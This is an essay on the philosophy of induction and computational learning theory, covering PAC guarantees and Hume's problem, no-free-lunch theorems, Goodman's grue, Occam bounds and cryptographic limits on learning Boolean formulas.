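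The ornithologist can't know in advance when the bold method will settle on the truth. The first white raven might be the 91st or the ten-millionth, and until it appears the method gives the same answer in either case. Even a method that has settled on the truth doesn't signal that it has. The answer also concerns only ravens that somebody eventually observes.

A long-standing objection is that success in the limit permits any behaviour in the short run. The contrary method succeeds in the end too, although it begins by denying what every observation suggests. Formal learning theorists reply that a method should also change its answer as few times as possible. The bold method changes its answer at most once. The contrary method may change twice, because it must eventually switch to "all ravens are black" in case that is true, and a white raven may then appear. To be sure of at most one change,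 the ornithologist must answer "all ravens are black" or give no answer as long as every raven observed is black. This restricts short-run behaviour, but the ornithologist can still wait as long as he likes before answering.

Harman and Kulkarni reject Strevens's suggestion that formal learning theory and statistical learning theory are versions of the same approach. The goal in formal learning theory is to find a hypothesis about an endless stream of data, whereas the goal in statistical learning theory is to label the next items well. A post office needs the statistical theory, because it can tolerate a small, known rate of error but can't use a promise that its machine will one day read zip codes correctly.

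An account of induction that doesn't use probabilities may still need assumptions. Kelly (2016), in *Learning theory and epistemology*, notes that learning problems can be easy, hard or unsolvable, and that a small change to a problem can move it from one category to another. Suppose that either all but finitely many swans are white or all but finitely many are black. No finite sample refutes either hypothesis, since all the swans in it could be exceptions. A method can still succeed by keeping its current answer until more than 70% of the swans seen so far are the other colour.

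If we allow a third possibility, that both colours keep turning up forever, an enemy can defeat any method. The enemy shows it white swans until it answers "nearly all white", then black swans until it answers "nearly all black", and so on. If the method ever fails to switch its answer to match the current run, the enemy continues that run forever, and the method is wrong. If it always switches, both colours keep turning up, and it never settles on the third answer, which is the true one.

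## Whether a PAC guarantee answers Hume's problem

Like the methods for learning about swans, PAC learning depends on assumptions about the world. One is that future cases come from the same distribution as past ones. The other is that the chosen class contains the target, or at least a rule close to it. If both are true, it follows mathematically that the learner will probably do well. But Hume asked what reason anyone has to believe such assumptions.

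### The sceptic's case

Suppose a learner has seen 532 animals and found a conjunction of features that separates the lions from the rest. A sceptic asks why anyone should rely on this rule tomorrow, and the learner produces the proof that 532 examples are enough. The sceptic accepts the proof, since Hume did not doubt mathematics, but asks about its premises. There is no contradiction in supposing that tomorrow's animals will come from a different distribution, or that no conjunction comes close to identifying lions, so no proof can rule out either possibility. The learner may reply that the distribution has been stable for years and that conjunctions have worked well before. But that reply argues from experience, so it is circular for the reason Hume gave.

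Hume's problem remains even though the learner claims only to be probably approximately correct. In *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021) read Hume's argument as covering probability too, since there is no contradiction in supposing that induction isn't even likely to give correct conclusions. The learner's figure of 99% comes from treating the examples as independent draws from the distribution that will also produce tomorrow's animals. Without that assumption, the theorem gives no figure. In his 2025 sequel to *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor*, Sterkenburg therefore describes this i.i.d. assumption as already a kind of "uniformity of nature" assumption.

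Kim and Kang (2026), in *Machine Learning Beyond Statistical Consistency for Hybrid AI*, make the stronger charge that PAC learning begs the question. They consider a learner whose target is a true probability, such as the chance of rain each day. Rain can fall whether the chance was 0.3, 0.5 or 0.9, so the learner can't count how many of its forecasts were wrong unless it already knows the true chances. The i.i.d. assumption addresses this by stipulating that the chance was the same every day. Kim and Kang call this circular because the learner needs a premise about the thing it is supposed to learn.

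It seems fairer to call the premise unsupported than circular. Someone who assumes that the chance of rain never changes hasn't assumed what that chance is, and still needs the weather records to find out. The argument for circularity also doesn't apply to yes/no concepts, where each animal's label shows whether the rule was right.

Kim and Kang's example of learning without such a premise is the probability of a sentence within the finite record of everything people have said and written so far. A machine with that complete record could compute the probability exactly, but it would not draw any conclusion about unobserved cases. Kim and Kang acknowledge that their result doesn't cover a sentence nobody has used yet, which is the kind of case Hume was asking about.

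### No free lunch

A learner has ten melons, numbered from lightest to heaviest. The learner cuts open five and finds that melons 1, 3 and 5 are unripe and melons 7 and 9 are ripe. Each of the other five may be ripe or unripe, which leaves 2⁵ = 32 possibilities.

Whatever the learner predicts about the five uncut melons, it is right about all of them in one of the 32 possibilities. It makes one mistake in 5 of them, two mistakes in 10, three mistakes in 10, four mistakes in 5 and five mistakes in 1. Averaged over the 32 possibilities, it gets half the melons wrong. The same is true of a learner that predicts the exact opposite.

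In the 1990s, the computer scientists David Wolpert and Cullen Schaffer proved general versions of this result, which became known as the no-free-lunch theorems. Wolpert concluded that "all learning algorithms are equivalent" on average. A common way to choose between methods is cross-validation, which tries each on data held back from training and keeps the one that does best. On Wolpert's view, keeping the one that does *worst* is just as justified. *Induction and the rule of succession through a possibilistic inferential model lens* (2026) quotes Bertrand Russell's remark that if Hume's problem has no solution, "there is no intellectual difference between sanity and insanity". The no-free-lunch theorems can seem to prove that he was right to worry.

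However, the average gives all 32 possibilities the same weight. This amounts to assuming that a coin toss decides whether each uncut melon is ripe, so the cut melons carry no information about the uncut ones. Even after a thousand ripe melons in a row, the chance that the next is ripe would be one half. Sterkenburg and Grünwald cite a 1995 analysis by Rao and colleagues, who observed that learning is by definition impossible in such a universe. It is therefore unsurprising that all learners do equally badly there.

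Equal weights imply very confident beliefs, even though they may look like a neutral way to express ignorance. Someone who gives equal weight to every combination of ripe and unripe among 1,000 melons must be more than 99% sure that between 450 and 550 of them are ripe. If the same policy is applied to cases with 20 features, the chance that the target is one of the 3.5 billion conjunctions is less than one in 10^315,000.

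Wolpert replied that anyone who prefers different weights has to justify them, and that as many choices of weights favour one algorithm as favour its rival. Sterkenburg and Grünwald answer that Wolpert's own weights need just as much justification. They also see no good reason to think that nature draws learning problems from any distribution, uniform or not.

The sceptic does not need an argument about averages, because for any fixed procedure that turns data into predictions, there is some situation in which it fails and another procedure succeeds. Hilary Putnam proved a result of this kind in 1963. Roughly, for any prediction program, each melon could turn out to be the opposite of what the program predicts. The program would then always be wrong, but a second program could compute the first one's predictions and reverse them, so it would always be right. This is a version of Hume's point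 that no proof can show that induction will work.

None of this contradicts the PAC theorems, which concern only targets in the chosen class. Suppose the learner assumes that a melon is ripe exactly when it weighs at least some fixed amount. Only 11 of the 1,024 ways to label ten melons fit this assumption. Melons 2 and 4 must then be unripe and melons 8 and 10 ripe, which leaves only melon 6 in doubt and reduces the possible labelings of these five melons from 32 to two.

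### Grue melons

But the PAC bounds do not justify the assumption that ripe melons are the heavy ones. A second class also has one rule for each cut-off, but under each rule odd-numbered melons are ripe from the cut-off upwards and even-numbered melons are ripe only below it. This class fits the five cut melons perfectly too, yet it implies that melons 2 and 4 are ripe and melons 8 and 10 are unripe. Both classes contain 11 rules and have a VC dimension of 1, so their PAC bounds are the same.

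The philosopher Nelson Goodman posed this problem in 1954 with the word "grue". An emerald is grue if someone examines it before a certain date and it is green, or if nobody does and it is blue. Every emerald examined so far has been both green and grue, but the two words lead to different predictions about emeralds first examined after that date. As Sterkenburg and Grünwald put it, even if we were assured that extending past patterns into the future is justified, we would not know which patterns to extend, because the past always contains several.

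The i.i.d. assumption solves part of this problem. The cut melons are a misleading sample because they all have odd numbers. If the learner drew melons at random, it would soon cut some even-numbered ones and find out which class was wrong. A learner unsure which of the two classes to use can combine them into one class of 22 rules, which adds only about 14 examples to the bound for ε = 0.05.

Two difficulties remain. A learner could reverse the labels of any set of melons, not just the even-numbered ones, and if it admits every such variant, its class contains all 1,024 labellings and it is back to 32 possibilities. To avoid this, it has to exclude most of the variants before seeing any data. A random sample also can't help with Goodman's original example, because it contains only emeralds from before the date and the question is about emeralds from after it. If emeralds turned out to be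 grue, the i.i.d. assumption would be false.

### What the Occam theorem rewards

A natural objection is that "grue" is more complicated than "green", and that a sensible learner prefers simple rules. This preference is called Occam's razor. In 1987 Blumer, Ehrenfeucht, Haussler and Warmuth published a theorem under the title "Occam's Razor", and many textbooks have presented it as a justification of the principle.

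In the simplest case, a learner looks for a rule that fits the sample and takes at most 100 bits to write down. There are fewer than 2^101 such rules, so by the bound for finite classes, 1,493 examples are enough for ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01. Blumer and colleagues also let the length of the rule grow with the sample, provided that it grows more slowly. If the target can be written in ℓ bits, the algorithm must find a rule of at most

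ℓ^c · m^α bits

that fits the m examples, where c is at least 1 and α is less than 1. They proved that every algorithm that can do this is a PAC learner. For instance, with ℓ = 100, c = 1 and α = ½, the rule may have 100√m bits. For 100 examples that allows 1,000 bits, so the rule could simply list the labels. For 1.92 million examples it allows about 139,000 bits, a fourteenth of the length of such a list, and at that point the bound guarantees an error of at most 5%.

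So a learner that compresses its data this much will probably predict well. But the proof uses the length of the rules only to limit how many there are. Suppose the learner had picked 2^101 rules in advance from among those that take a million bits to write down. If one of them fits the sample, practically the same number of examples, 1,493, is enough. Cosma Shalizi, in *"Occam"-style Bounds for Long Programs*, considers rules picked out by prime serial numbers. Most of these are very long and complicated, but he argues that the bound still holds because there are few of them, and that a random set of the same density would work as well. The computer scientist Judea Pearl had already written in 1978 that simplicity was only incidental to results of this type.

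Herrmann, in *PAC Learning and Occam's Razor*, uses this point to argue against the textbook reading. He describes an "Anti-Occam" learner that considers only the most complex rules, and argues that it needs no more examples than an Occam learner. Keinath-Esmail and Louis (2025), in *The Uses and Limitations of Occam Algorithms*, object that there may be no most complex rules, since one can always write a longer one, and that the target may not be among the rules such a learner considers. A learner that starts with short rules and keeps raising the length limit will eventually include the target, whatever it is. They still agree with Herrmann that the theorem gives no reason to think simple rules are more likely to be true. In their view, length is a practical way to organise a search, and any other quantity with a natural starting point could in principle be used instead.

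The length of a hypothesis also depends on the language used to state it. Someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" (blue before the date and green after it) could define "green" only by mentioning the date, and would find it the more complicated word. The VC dimension avoids this problem because it depends on which labellings a class contains, not on how anyone describes them. But it measures only whole classes, so it gives no reason to prefer "green" to "grue".

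In *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor*, Sterkenburg defends a weaker form of the principle. A class with a lower VC dimension has a better guarantee, so people who want that guarantee have a reason to express what they already believe about a problem in as simple a class as they can. Their beliefs limit how simple the class should be. Without that limit, the best choice would be a class with a single rule, which leaves nothing to learn. The argument doesn't require the world to be simple, but it doesn't help someone who has no beliefs to start from.

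Sterkenburg's sequel applies the argument to structural risk minimisation, which accepts a somewhat worse fit to the data in order to use a simpler class. Suppose a learner separates two kinds of fish with a curve. It can treat all quadratic curves alike or prefer straight lines. Preferring lines makes the limit on the error tighter if the learner ends up with a line and looser if it doesn't. Whether it ends up with a line depends on the unknown distribution, so the theory can't guarantee in advance that the preference will tighten the limit.

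The learner must also choose its classes before it sees the data. Otherwise it could write a complicated rule that fits the sample perfectly and declare a class containing only that rule. The formula would then require only 93 examples, but the guarantee would not apply, because it covers only rules that were candidates before the sample was drawn.

### Justified relative to a model

Sterkenburg and Grünwald accept that every fixed procedure from data to predictions has a bias that will make it fail in some situations. But they think it is wrong to describe most learning algorithms as procedures of this kind. The method that picks the rule with the fewest mistakes, for example, needs a hypothesis class as well as data. The bias is in the class, and we can ask whether the method makes good use of whatever class it is given.

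The answer is that it does. With a finite class H and m examples, the expected error of the chosen rule exceeds that of the best rule in the class by at most

√( ln|H| / 2m ).

For conjunctions over 20 features and 10,000 examples, a method that picks the rule with the fewest mistakes on the examples will have an error rate within 3.3 percentage points of the best conjunction's. By the same mathematics, a method that picks the rule with the *most* mistakes will come within 3.3 points of the worst. Sterkenburg and Grünwald consider it absurd to call these two methods equally justified. They call the justification for the first method model-relative, because anyone with reason to believe that the class of rules is good also has reason to trust the method.

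The comparison relies on the i.i.d. assumption. If all the labels were reversed as soon as training ended, the method that picks the worst rule would do better. Sterkenburg and Grünwald make this point, and treat the assumption as part of the problem that the learning method is meant to solve.

Some Bayesians offer a different kind of justification. *From Hume to Jaynes* (2025) treats induction as an extension of logic to incomplete information, and Hume's problem as a question of rational consistency. Consistency is a weak requirement, because a person who gives equal weight to all 32 possibilities for the melons is perfectly consistent but will never learn anything about the uncut melons by cutting others open. How good a Bayesian's conclusions are depends on the starting weights, much as a PAC learner's conclusions depend on its class.

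### Norton's local facts

Appealing to a hypothesis class raises the question of where the class came from. The philosopher Elliott Sober argued that Hume went wrong in looking for one principle behind every induction. Each inductive inference needs some assumption, but it doesn't follow that they all need the same one. An assumption about melons might come from botany, and one about handwriting from knowledge of how people write.

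John Norton goes further in his material theory of induction, published in 2003, and denies that any general schema licenses inductive inferences. In one of his examples, a few samples of bismuth melt at 271°C, and it is reasonable to conclude that all bismuth does. The same inference about the melting point of wax would be poor. The two arguments have the same form but differ in strength because of facts about their subject matter. Samples of a chemical element generally agree in such properties, whereas "wax" covers a variety of mixtures.

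On this view, the PAC bounds look like an attempt to find a schema where none exists, since they give the same number of examples for melting points as for lions. A learning theorist can reply that Norton's fact about elements serves as a hypothesis class. If all samples of bismuth melt at the same temperature, the learner needs only one accurate measurement to find that temperature. Norton would say that the fact alone justifies the inference. That is plausible for bismuth, but less so for a post office machine that reads handwriting. Knowledge of how people write may suggest a class, but the number of examples the machine needs comes from the theorem.

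Norton hopes that his theory avoids Hume's problem, because it appeals to no universal principle that would have to support itself. But people learned that chemical elements are uniform only by generalising from samples of many elements, and that inference relied on further facts, so there is now a regress instead of a circle. The philosopher Samir Okasha finds this less troubling than resting all of science on one enormous, untestable assumption. Sterkenburg and Grünwald are not convinced that it settles the matter. They add that the regress soon reaches beliefs that nobody got from a learning algorithm, and then becomes the old problem of induction. Marc Lange objects to the idea that local knowledge always comes first, describing historical cases in which scientists generalised with hardly any theory of the subject.

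### Valiant's living learners

Valiant names both assumptions in his 2013 book. The Invariance Assumption is that the conditions in which a learner applies a rule are not fundamentally different from those in which it learned the rule. The Learnable Regularity Assumption is that the world contains regularities that a learner can find with a feasible amount of computation. This requires more than a target in the right class, since a regularity that would take longer than the age of the universe to find would not satisfy it.

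Valiant thinks such regularities exist because living things have found them. People and animals learn to recognise food and danger from limited experience, with brains that have limited computing power. He also treats evolution as a restricted form of PAC learning, in which a population learns from which of its members survive and reproduce. This is a good reply to anyone who takes the no-free-lunch average as a description of the actual world, because no animal could have learned what to eat if coin tosses had decided which plants were poisonous.

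As a reply to Hume, the argument relies on past success, and Hume rejected arguments of that kind as circular. The dodo's ancestors had lived for a very long time on an island where large animals were no threat, and the dodo's lack of fear served it well until sailors arrived. The achievements of artificial learners are also past successes, and *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) concludes that the enormous practical success of machine learning has not eliminated the philosophical problem. Schrier remarks in his review that Valiant doesn't pursue the connection with Hume.

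### Checking the conditions

A PAC guarantee therefore makes it reasonable to rely on the learned rule if the guarantee's two conditions hold, and the theorem quantifies how reasonable. Learners can check both conditions to some extent, but one more than the other.

The assumption about the class is the easier one to check, and a learner can test it with data if the examples are i.i.d. If no conjunction comes close to picking out the lions, even the best one will make many mistakes on a large enough sample. The learner can also set aside some labelled cases and use them only to test the finished rule. About a thousand are enough for a good estimate of the error of any single rule, regardless of how the learner found it or what class it came from.

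To check the i.i.d. assumption, the learner can compare old cases with new ones. Suppose that 100 of 500 animals had manes last year, and 150 of 500 have them this year. If the true proportion hadn't changed, a gap this large would arise less than once in a thousand comparisons, so the distribution has probably shifted. But a rise from 20% to 22% would usually go unnoticed in samples of this size. The comparison can also miss a change in the labels. If a scrawl is as common as before but more writers now mean an O by it, only fresh labels can reveal the change.

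All these tests compare cases already observed. They can show that the distribution changed between last year and this year, but they can't show that it will stay the same next year. Karl Popper, who agreed with Hume that induction has no logical justification, thought that science advances by proposing bold theories and trying to refute them. One could treat the i.i.d. assumption the same way, keeping it until a test gives evidence against it. This policy catches many errors, but usually only after the learner has begun to make them.

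## The case for counting computing time in a theory of induction

Even if both conditions of the PAC guarantee hold and the learner has enough examples, it still has to find a rule that fits them. In *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, Aaronson concludes that induction can't just be seeing enough data and then generalising, because finding a suitable generalisation may take an immense amount of computation.

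People and animals plainly learn, even though Hume's argument can seem to suggest that learning is impossible. In *PHYS771 Lecture 15*, Aaronson therefore asks how learning happens and how efficient it can be. A theory that covers only which conclusions the data support, as Harman and Kulkarni's does, can't show how efficient learning can be, and it makes some hopeless learning problems look easy.

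### Ciphers as rules that nobody can learn

Suppose a cipher scrambles messages with a secret 128-bit key. Each case is a message, and its label is "yes" if the scrambled message begins with a 1. Each key gives one rule, so the class contains 2^128 rules. By the bound for finite classes, 1,867 examples are statistically enough for ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01, which is a modest number.

The obvious way to find a rule that fits is to try the keys one by one. At a billion billion keys per second, trying them all would take about ten trillion years, nearly 800 times the age of the universe. If the cipher is good, no method is much faster, and a learner with a realistic amount of time will predict the labels of new messages no better than a coin toss would.

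Valiant made this argument in a few lines of his 1984 paper. He considered a cipher whose encoding function an attacker can't feasibly work out, even approximately, after choosing messages and seeing how the cipher encodes them. This means the function is unlearnable, even for a learner who may ask questions. Yet anyone who has the key can compute it quickly. So if such ciphers exist, some functions are easy to compute but infeasible to learn. Valiant called this circumstantial evidence, because the existence of such ciphers was a conjecture.

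His remark leaves open how complicated a function must be to be unlearnable. Perhaps only elaborate scrambling is hard to learn, and the simpler rules people care about are all easy. Kearns and Valiant (1994), in *Cryptographic Limitations on Learning Boolean Formulae and Finite Automata*, therefore looked for the simplest functions that are hard to learn.

### Eve as a learner

Kearns and Valiant used public-key cryptography, in which anyone can encode a message but only the owner of the private key can decode it. In RSA, Alice multiplies two secret primes and publishes the product, N, along with a number e. Suppose the primes are 3 and 11, so N = 33, and e = 3. To send her the number 5, Bob computes 5³ = 125 and sends the remainder on division by 33, which is 26. Alice's private key is 7, which she worked out from the two primes. She raises 26 to the power of 7, takes the remainder again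 and gets back 5. Anyone can factor 33, but real keys use primes with hundreds of digits, which makes N much harder to factor.

Eve is listening to the channel. She can encode any message herself, so she can produce as many pairs like (26, 5) as she wants. Each pair is an example of the decoding function. If she could learn that function from examples, she could read Bob's messages.

Kearns and Valiant call this a fair learning problem because a short rule, the one that uses Alice's key, fits the examples. They contrast it with the one-time pad, in which Alice and Bob meet beforehand and share a long list of random bits. Eve can't decode those messages either, but whereas with RSA she has all the information she needs, here she lacks it, and no amount of computing would help her.

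The remaining step is to make the decoding function as simple as possible. Kearns and Valiant reduce the label to a single bit, which in the example amounts to whether Bob's number was odd. By an earlier result, anyone who can predict this bit even slightly better than chance can recover the whole number. They also add some of the arithmetic to each example. Along with 26, the learner gets the remainders of its second and fourth powers, 16 and 25. Since 7 = 1 + 2 + 4, Alice only has to multiply 26 × 16 × 25 = 10,400 and take the remainder, which is 5. The extra numbers give nothing away, because Eve could have computed them herself. But they leave so little work for someone with the key that a Boolean formula of moderate size can do it. (A Boolean formula combines yes/no features with "and", "or" and "not".)

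It follows that an efficient learner for Boolean formulas, even one that did only slightly better than guessing, would provide an efficient method for each of three problems:

- decoding RSA messages without the private key;
- factoring Blum integers, which are products of two primes that each leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 4, such as 33;
- recognising quadratic residues, which means telling whether a number is the remainder of some square on division by N, without knowing N's factors.

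The theorem therefore assumes that at least one of these problems is infeasible. Kearns and Valiant prove the same result for finite automata and for shallow circuits that they describe as simplified neural networks. A finite automaton reads a string one symbol at a time, moves among a fixed number of states as it reads, and then outputs yes or no. Such machines can recognise the sentences of simple grammars, so Aaronson's example of an intractable learning problem is inferring the rules of a grammar from random examples of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences.

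The difficulty of learning also depends on how the learner gets its examples. Dana Angluin had found an efficient algorithm that learns finite automata if it may ask about strings of its own choosing. Under the assumptions above, no efficient algorithm can learn them from random examples alone. Valiant pointed out that a good cipher can't be learned efficiently even with such questions.

### How secure are the assumptions?

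Anyone who can factor N can solve all three problems, so the assumptions could fail together. Peter Shor showed in 1994 that a quantum computer could factor numbers in polynomial time. Kearns and Valiant's theorem therefore gives no reason to think that a learner with a large quantum computer would fail.

In December 2026 the AI companies Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their researchers had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They named no algorithms, so we can't tell from the announcement whether the weaknesses affect any of the three assumptions. The newer post-quantum standards use different mathematics and don't share the weaknesses.

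If all three assumptions were false, this proof that formulas are hard to learn would fail, but that would not give us a way to learn them. Kearns and Valiant also describe a general method that works with any public-key scheme. A class of rules rich enough to express decoding with the key is as hard to learn as the scheme is to break. To apply this method to small formulas, a replacement scheme would need similarly simple decoding.

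Theorists still rely on assumptions of this kind. *Fitting and Learning Basis-Restricted Propositional Formulas* (2026) sorts formulas by the connectives they may contain and shows which have an Occam algorithm, one that compresses the sample enough to guarantee learning. Such an algorithm exists for formulas built only with "and", only with "or", only with "not" or only with "exclusive or". Under cryptographic assumptions, none exists for any other choice of connectives, including "and" together with "or".

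### When the form of the answer makes learning hard

In Kearns and Valiant's theorem, the learner may state its answer in any form that is quick to apply. Some other problems are hard only because the answer must take a particular form, as in the earlier case of rules that join three conjunctions with "or". In *Computational Limitations on Learning from Examples*, Pitt and Valiant (1988) proved that even with two conjunctions, no efficient algorithm can learn such rules and state its answer in the same form, called two-term disjunctive normal form (DNF), unless RP = NP.

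Their proof begins with an NP-complete puzzle, which means a fast method for solving it would give fast methods for every problem in NP. The puzzle can be put as a seating problem in which a host has to divide guests between two tables so that certain groups don't sit entirely at one table. Suppose the guests are Ann, Bob, Cal and Dee, and the host must split up Ann and Bob, Bob and Cal, and the trio of Ann, Cal and Dee.

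This becomes a learning problem if each guest has their own feature (A, B, C or D). Each guest has a positive example that lacks only that guest's feature, and each group has a negative example that lacks exactly its members' features. The last two columns show whether each half of the formula "(B and D) or (A and C)" is true.

| Missing features | Label | B and D | A and C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | true | false |
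| B | yes | false | true |
| C | yes | true | false |
| D | yes | false | true |
| A, B | no | false | false |
| B, C | no | false | false |
| A, C, D | no | false | false |

The formula fits all seven examples, and the host can get a seating plan from it. Ann and Cal sit at the first table because their features don't appear in the first conjunction, and Bob and Dee sit at the second. The negative examples prevent a whole group from sitting at one table. If a whole group sat at the first table, the first conjunction would contain none of its members' features, so the group's negative example would satisfy that conjunction and the formula would wrongly accept it. Conversely, every successful seating plan gives a formula that fits, so a suitable formula exists exactly when a seating plan does.

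Now let each of the seven examples have a probability of 1/7, and set ε at 0.1. A rule that gets even one example wrong has an error of at least 1/7, which is more than ε, so a PAC learner must, with high probability, find a formula that fits them all. This is easy with four guests, but with 100 there are about 10^30 ways to seat them. An efficient learner would solve every such puzzle that has a solution.

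### The same concepts in another form

As with three conjunctions, the difficulty disappears if the learner may answer in a different form, in this case a 2-CNF formula. To convert the formula above, take one literal from each conjunction in every possible way:

(B and D) or (A and C) = (B or A) and (B or C) and (D or A) and (D or C).

If B and D are both true, every clause on the right is true, because each contains B or D. The same holds if A and C are both true. If neither conjunction is true, each conjunction contains a false literal, and the clause that pairs those two literals is false. So the two sides always have the same truth value, and a learner can learn the right-hand side efficiently by striking out clauses.

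On the seven examples, that method ends up with a rule equivalent to "at most one feature is missing", which fits all of them but doesn't show where anyone should sit. The method succeeds as a learner because it doesn't have to solve the seating puzzle. It ignores negative examples, so it would return the same rule whichever groups the host had to split up, even if no seating plan worked.

Pitt and Valiant do not find this paradoxical, because a learner may be able to observe patterns in the data even when having to express them in a particular form makes the task intractable. They give a similar result for rules such as "it is an elephant if it has at least five of these twelve features". Requiring all the relevant features to count equally makes finding such a rule infeasible unless RP = NP. The problem becomes tractable if the learner may give the features different weights.

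The larger class, 2-CNF, requires more data. With 100 features, ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01, the bound is about 4,500 examples for two-term DNF formulas and about 277,000 for 2-CNF. The 2-CNF learner must consider 20,000 possible clauses, and checking each one against every example takes about 5.5 billion steps, which is easy for a computer. Two-term DNF would be the better choice if only the number of examples mattered, but a learner with limited time may do better with 2-CNF.

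Someone who only wants predictions can accept the 2-CNF formula, but the problem is much harder for someone who thinks there are two kinds of positive case and wants a description of each. More examples may not help, since the learner in the seating puzzle can see every example and still not find the formula.

These results assume only that RP ≠ NP, but they apply only when the learner's answer must take a specified form. When Kearns and Valiant published their theorem, they knew of no such result for finite automata. *Pre-Reduction Graph Products* (2014) showed that, unless RP = NP, no efficient algorithm can learn finite automata if its answer must also be a finite automaton.

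If the number of conjunctions isn't fixed, the conversion can produce very long clauses, and there are too many long clauses to check. In their early survey, Kearns and colleagues called the learnability of unrestricted DNF formulas a "tantalizing open problem".

Because form matters, what counts as a simple answer again depends on the language, as in Goodman's riddle about "green" and "grue". Aaronson argues that vocabulary makes only a limited difference. A person who has the word "grue" but not "green" may need descriptions ten times as long, but not exponentially longer. An exponential gap can arise only between languages that differ in what they can express, as when one limits how deeply expressions may be nested. This is a good reason to think that the line between feasible and infeasible learning doesn't depend on the choice of vocabulary. But it doesn't settle which colour to expect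 of the next emerald, and Aaronson doesn't claim to have solved the riddle.

### If P = NP

In 1984 Valiant wondered whether all interesting classes would be learnable if P = NP. Pitt and Valiant answered that most reasonable ones would be. P contains the problems that an algorithm can solve in polynomial time, and NP contains those whose proposed solutions an algorithm can check in polynomial time. For all the classes discussed here, checking whether a given rule fits a sample is quick. If P = NP, finding a rule that fits would also be quick. The learner could then draw enough examples and output a rule of the right size that fits them. It could learn the cipher with the 128-bit key from 1,867 examples.

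If P = NP, induction would be limited mainly by data, and a theory that ignored computing time would miss little. So the case for including computing time depends on P ≠ NP. Nobody had proved this when Aaronson wrote in 2011, but he reported that essentially all complexity theorists assumed it. The cryptographic results may need a stronger assumption, because P ≠ NP might be true even if no good ciphers exist.

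### What deduction costs

P = NP would change deduction just as much. Kurt Gödel explained why in a 1956 letter to John von Neumann, before the question had its present name. Alonzo Church and Alan Turing had shown in the 1930s that no mechanical procedure can decide, for every mathematical statement, whether it has a proof. Gödel considered the narrower question of whether a statement has a proof of at most n symbols. A computer can always answer this by checking every string up to that length, but even with only two possible symbols, there are 2^1000 strings of length 1,000. If a machine could answer it in about n or n² steps, Gödel wrote, this would have "consequences of the greatest magnitude", because the machine could take over the mathematician's work on yes-or-no questions, apart from choosing the axioms.

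Checking a proof line by line is quick, so Gödel's problem is in NP. It is also NP-complete, which makes it as hard as the seating puzzle, up to a polynomial factor. The axioms settle whether a short proof exists, just as the examples settle whether a two-term formula fits them. In both problems, an answer is quick to check, but finding one may require an infeasible search.

Some methods of deduction can take a very long time to reach even obvious conclusions. For example, eleven pigeons can't fit into ten holes with at most one pigeon in each. The Boolean formula for this problem is a long list of conditions on which pigeon is in which hole, and there are 100 billion ways to assign the pigeons. Aaronson describes programs that try one arrangement after another because they don't detect the overall reason they all fail. Researchers have proved that, for large classes of such methods, the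 time needed grows exponentially with the number of pigeons. These proofs don't depend on assuming P ≠ NP, but they cover only particular methods.

Philosophers call this issue the problem of logical omniscience. Most formal accounts of knowledge imply that people know everything that follows from what they know. Anyone who has learned the rules of chess would then know whether White can force a win. In an example Aaronson takes from the philosopher Robert Stalnaker, most people can confirm that 43 × 37 = 1,591 but would struggle to find the prime factors of 1,591, although the two answers have the same content.

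Aaronson suggests that knowing often means having an efficient method for answering a family of questions. A person can have a fast method for multiplying without having one for factoring. A person can also combine such abilities without becoming omniscient. In 1965 Alan Cobham listed some simple functions and some ways of building new functions from old ones, and every function built this way can be computed in polynomial time.

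One difficulty is that a single question belongs to many families. Deciding whether 432,150 is prime may be hard for someone who treats it as an arbitrary large number but is easy for someone who notices that it ends in 0. Aaronson concedes that complexity theory has not come close to solving this difficulty fully.

### A second kind of reconciliation

PAC semantics connects deduction and induction by allowing rules learned from examples to serve as premises. Computational complexity also connects them, because both are computations that a reasoner has to carry out with limited time and memory. Traditionally, the two are distinguished by whether the premises guarantee the conclusion. When computing time is counted, it also matters whether a reasoner can reach the conclusion in a feasible number of steps, which is often impossible for both kinds of inference.

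Eve's position shows how close induction and deduction can be. As a learner, she can't find the short rule that fits her examples. She also can't deduce Alice's private key, although it follows by pure mathematics from the public numbers N and e. The examples give her no new information, because she made them herself from N and e, so she faces a single computation that can be described as either induction or deduction.

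Unlike Eve, most learners learn things about the world from their examples that they could not have deduced, which limits the parallel. With unlimited computing power, a reasoner could draw every conclusion that follows from a finite set of Boolean premises. A learner with the same power could find every rule in its class that fits its sample, but it would still have to assume that the next case will resemble the ones it has seen.

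## Objections to treating learning as a problem of computational complexity

Many results about what learners can feasibly do concern the worst case. A PAC learner must succeed for every distribution and every target in its class, but an actual learner faces only one of each. *Extending the Valiant Learning Model* (1988) observed that people had rarely used the model in practice, partly because the classes known to be learnable were too restricted. Buntine (1989), in *A Critique of the Valiant Model*, argued that the model could be far too pessimistic even about the simple tasks it covers.

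### Success in every case

Buntine imagines a steel plant that has to decide which products to anneal. Six yes/no attributes, such as whether the steel is cold-rolled, determine the answer, so there are 64 possible products. The plant's metallurgist has labelled 200 random examples. If the learner assumes nothing about the rule, its class contains all 2^64 ways to label the products, and the bound for finite classes limits the error to 23% at 90% confidence.

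But 200 random examples will usually include most of the 64 products, and the learner can look those up. If only four are missing, Buntine puts the error at about 4/64, or 6%. If all 200 examples showed the same product, the learner should expect to do much worse. The bound is 23% in both cases because it depends on the size of the sample, not its contents.

Buntine accepts that this is unavoidable for someone deciding how many examples to buy. For someone who already has the sample, he derives a limit on error that takes the sample's contents into account. The limit requires a Bayesian prior, a set of starting beliefs about how common each product is. In 24 simulated samples, the limit was usually just above the largest error that any rule fitting the sample could have, and occasionally below it. However, he generated the simulated products from the same prior that his formula assumes, so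 he didn't test what happens when the prior is wrong. A plant that can afford more labels doesn't need a prior, since it can test the finished rule on fresh cases.

Buntine also objects that the bound covers the worst rule that fits the sample, even though the learner will probably pick a better one. If a carton of 200 apples contains at most three bad ones, a worst-case analysis gives no assurance about the apple you take, but by common sense it is at least 98.5% likely to be good. That estimate assumes you take an apple more or less at random, whereas a learning algorithm doesn't choose at random among the rules that fit, so we can't average over them without deciding how much weight each deserves. With equal weights on all 2^64 rules, those that fit the sample are right about an unseen product exactly half the time, as with the uncut melons. Buntine wants weights that express real preferences,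 such as a preference for shorter rules. That is sensible when a plant's staff know its steel, but the resulting confidence is only as reliable as the weights.

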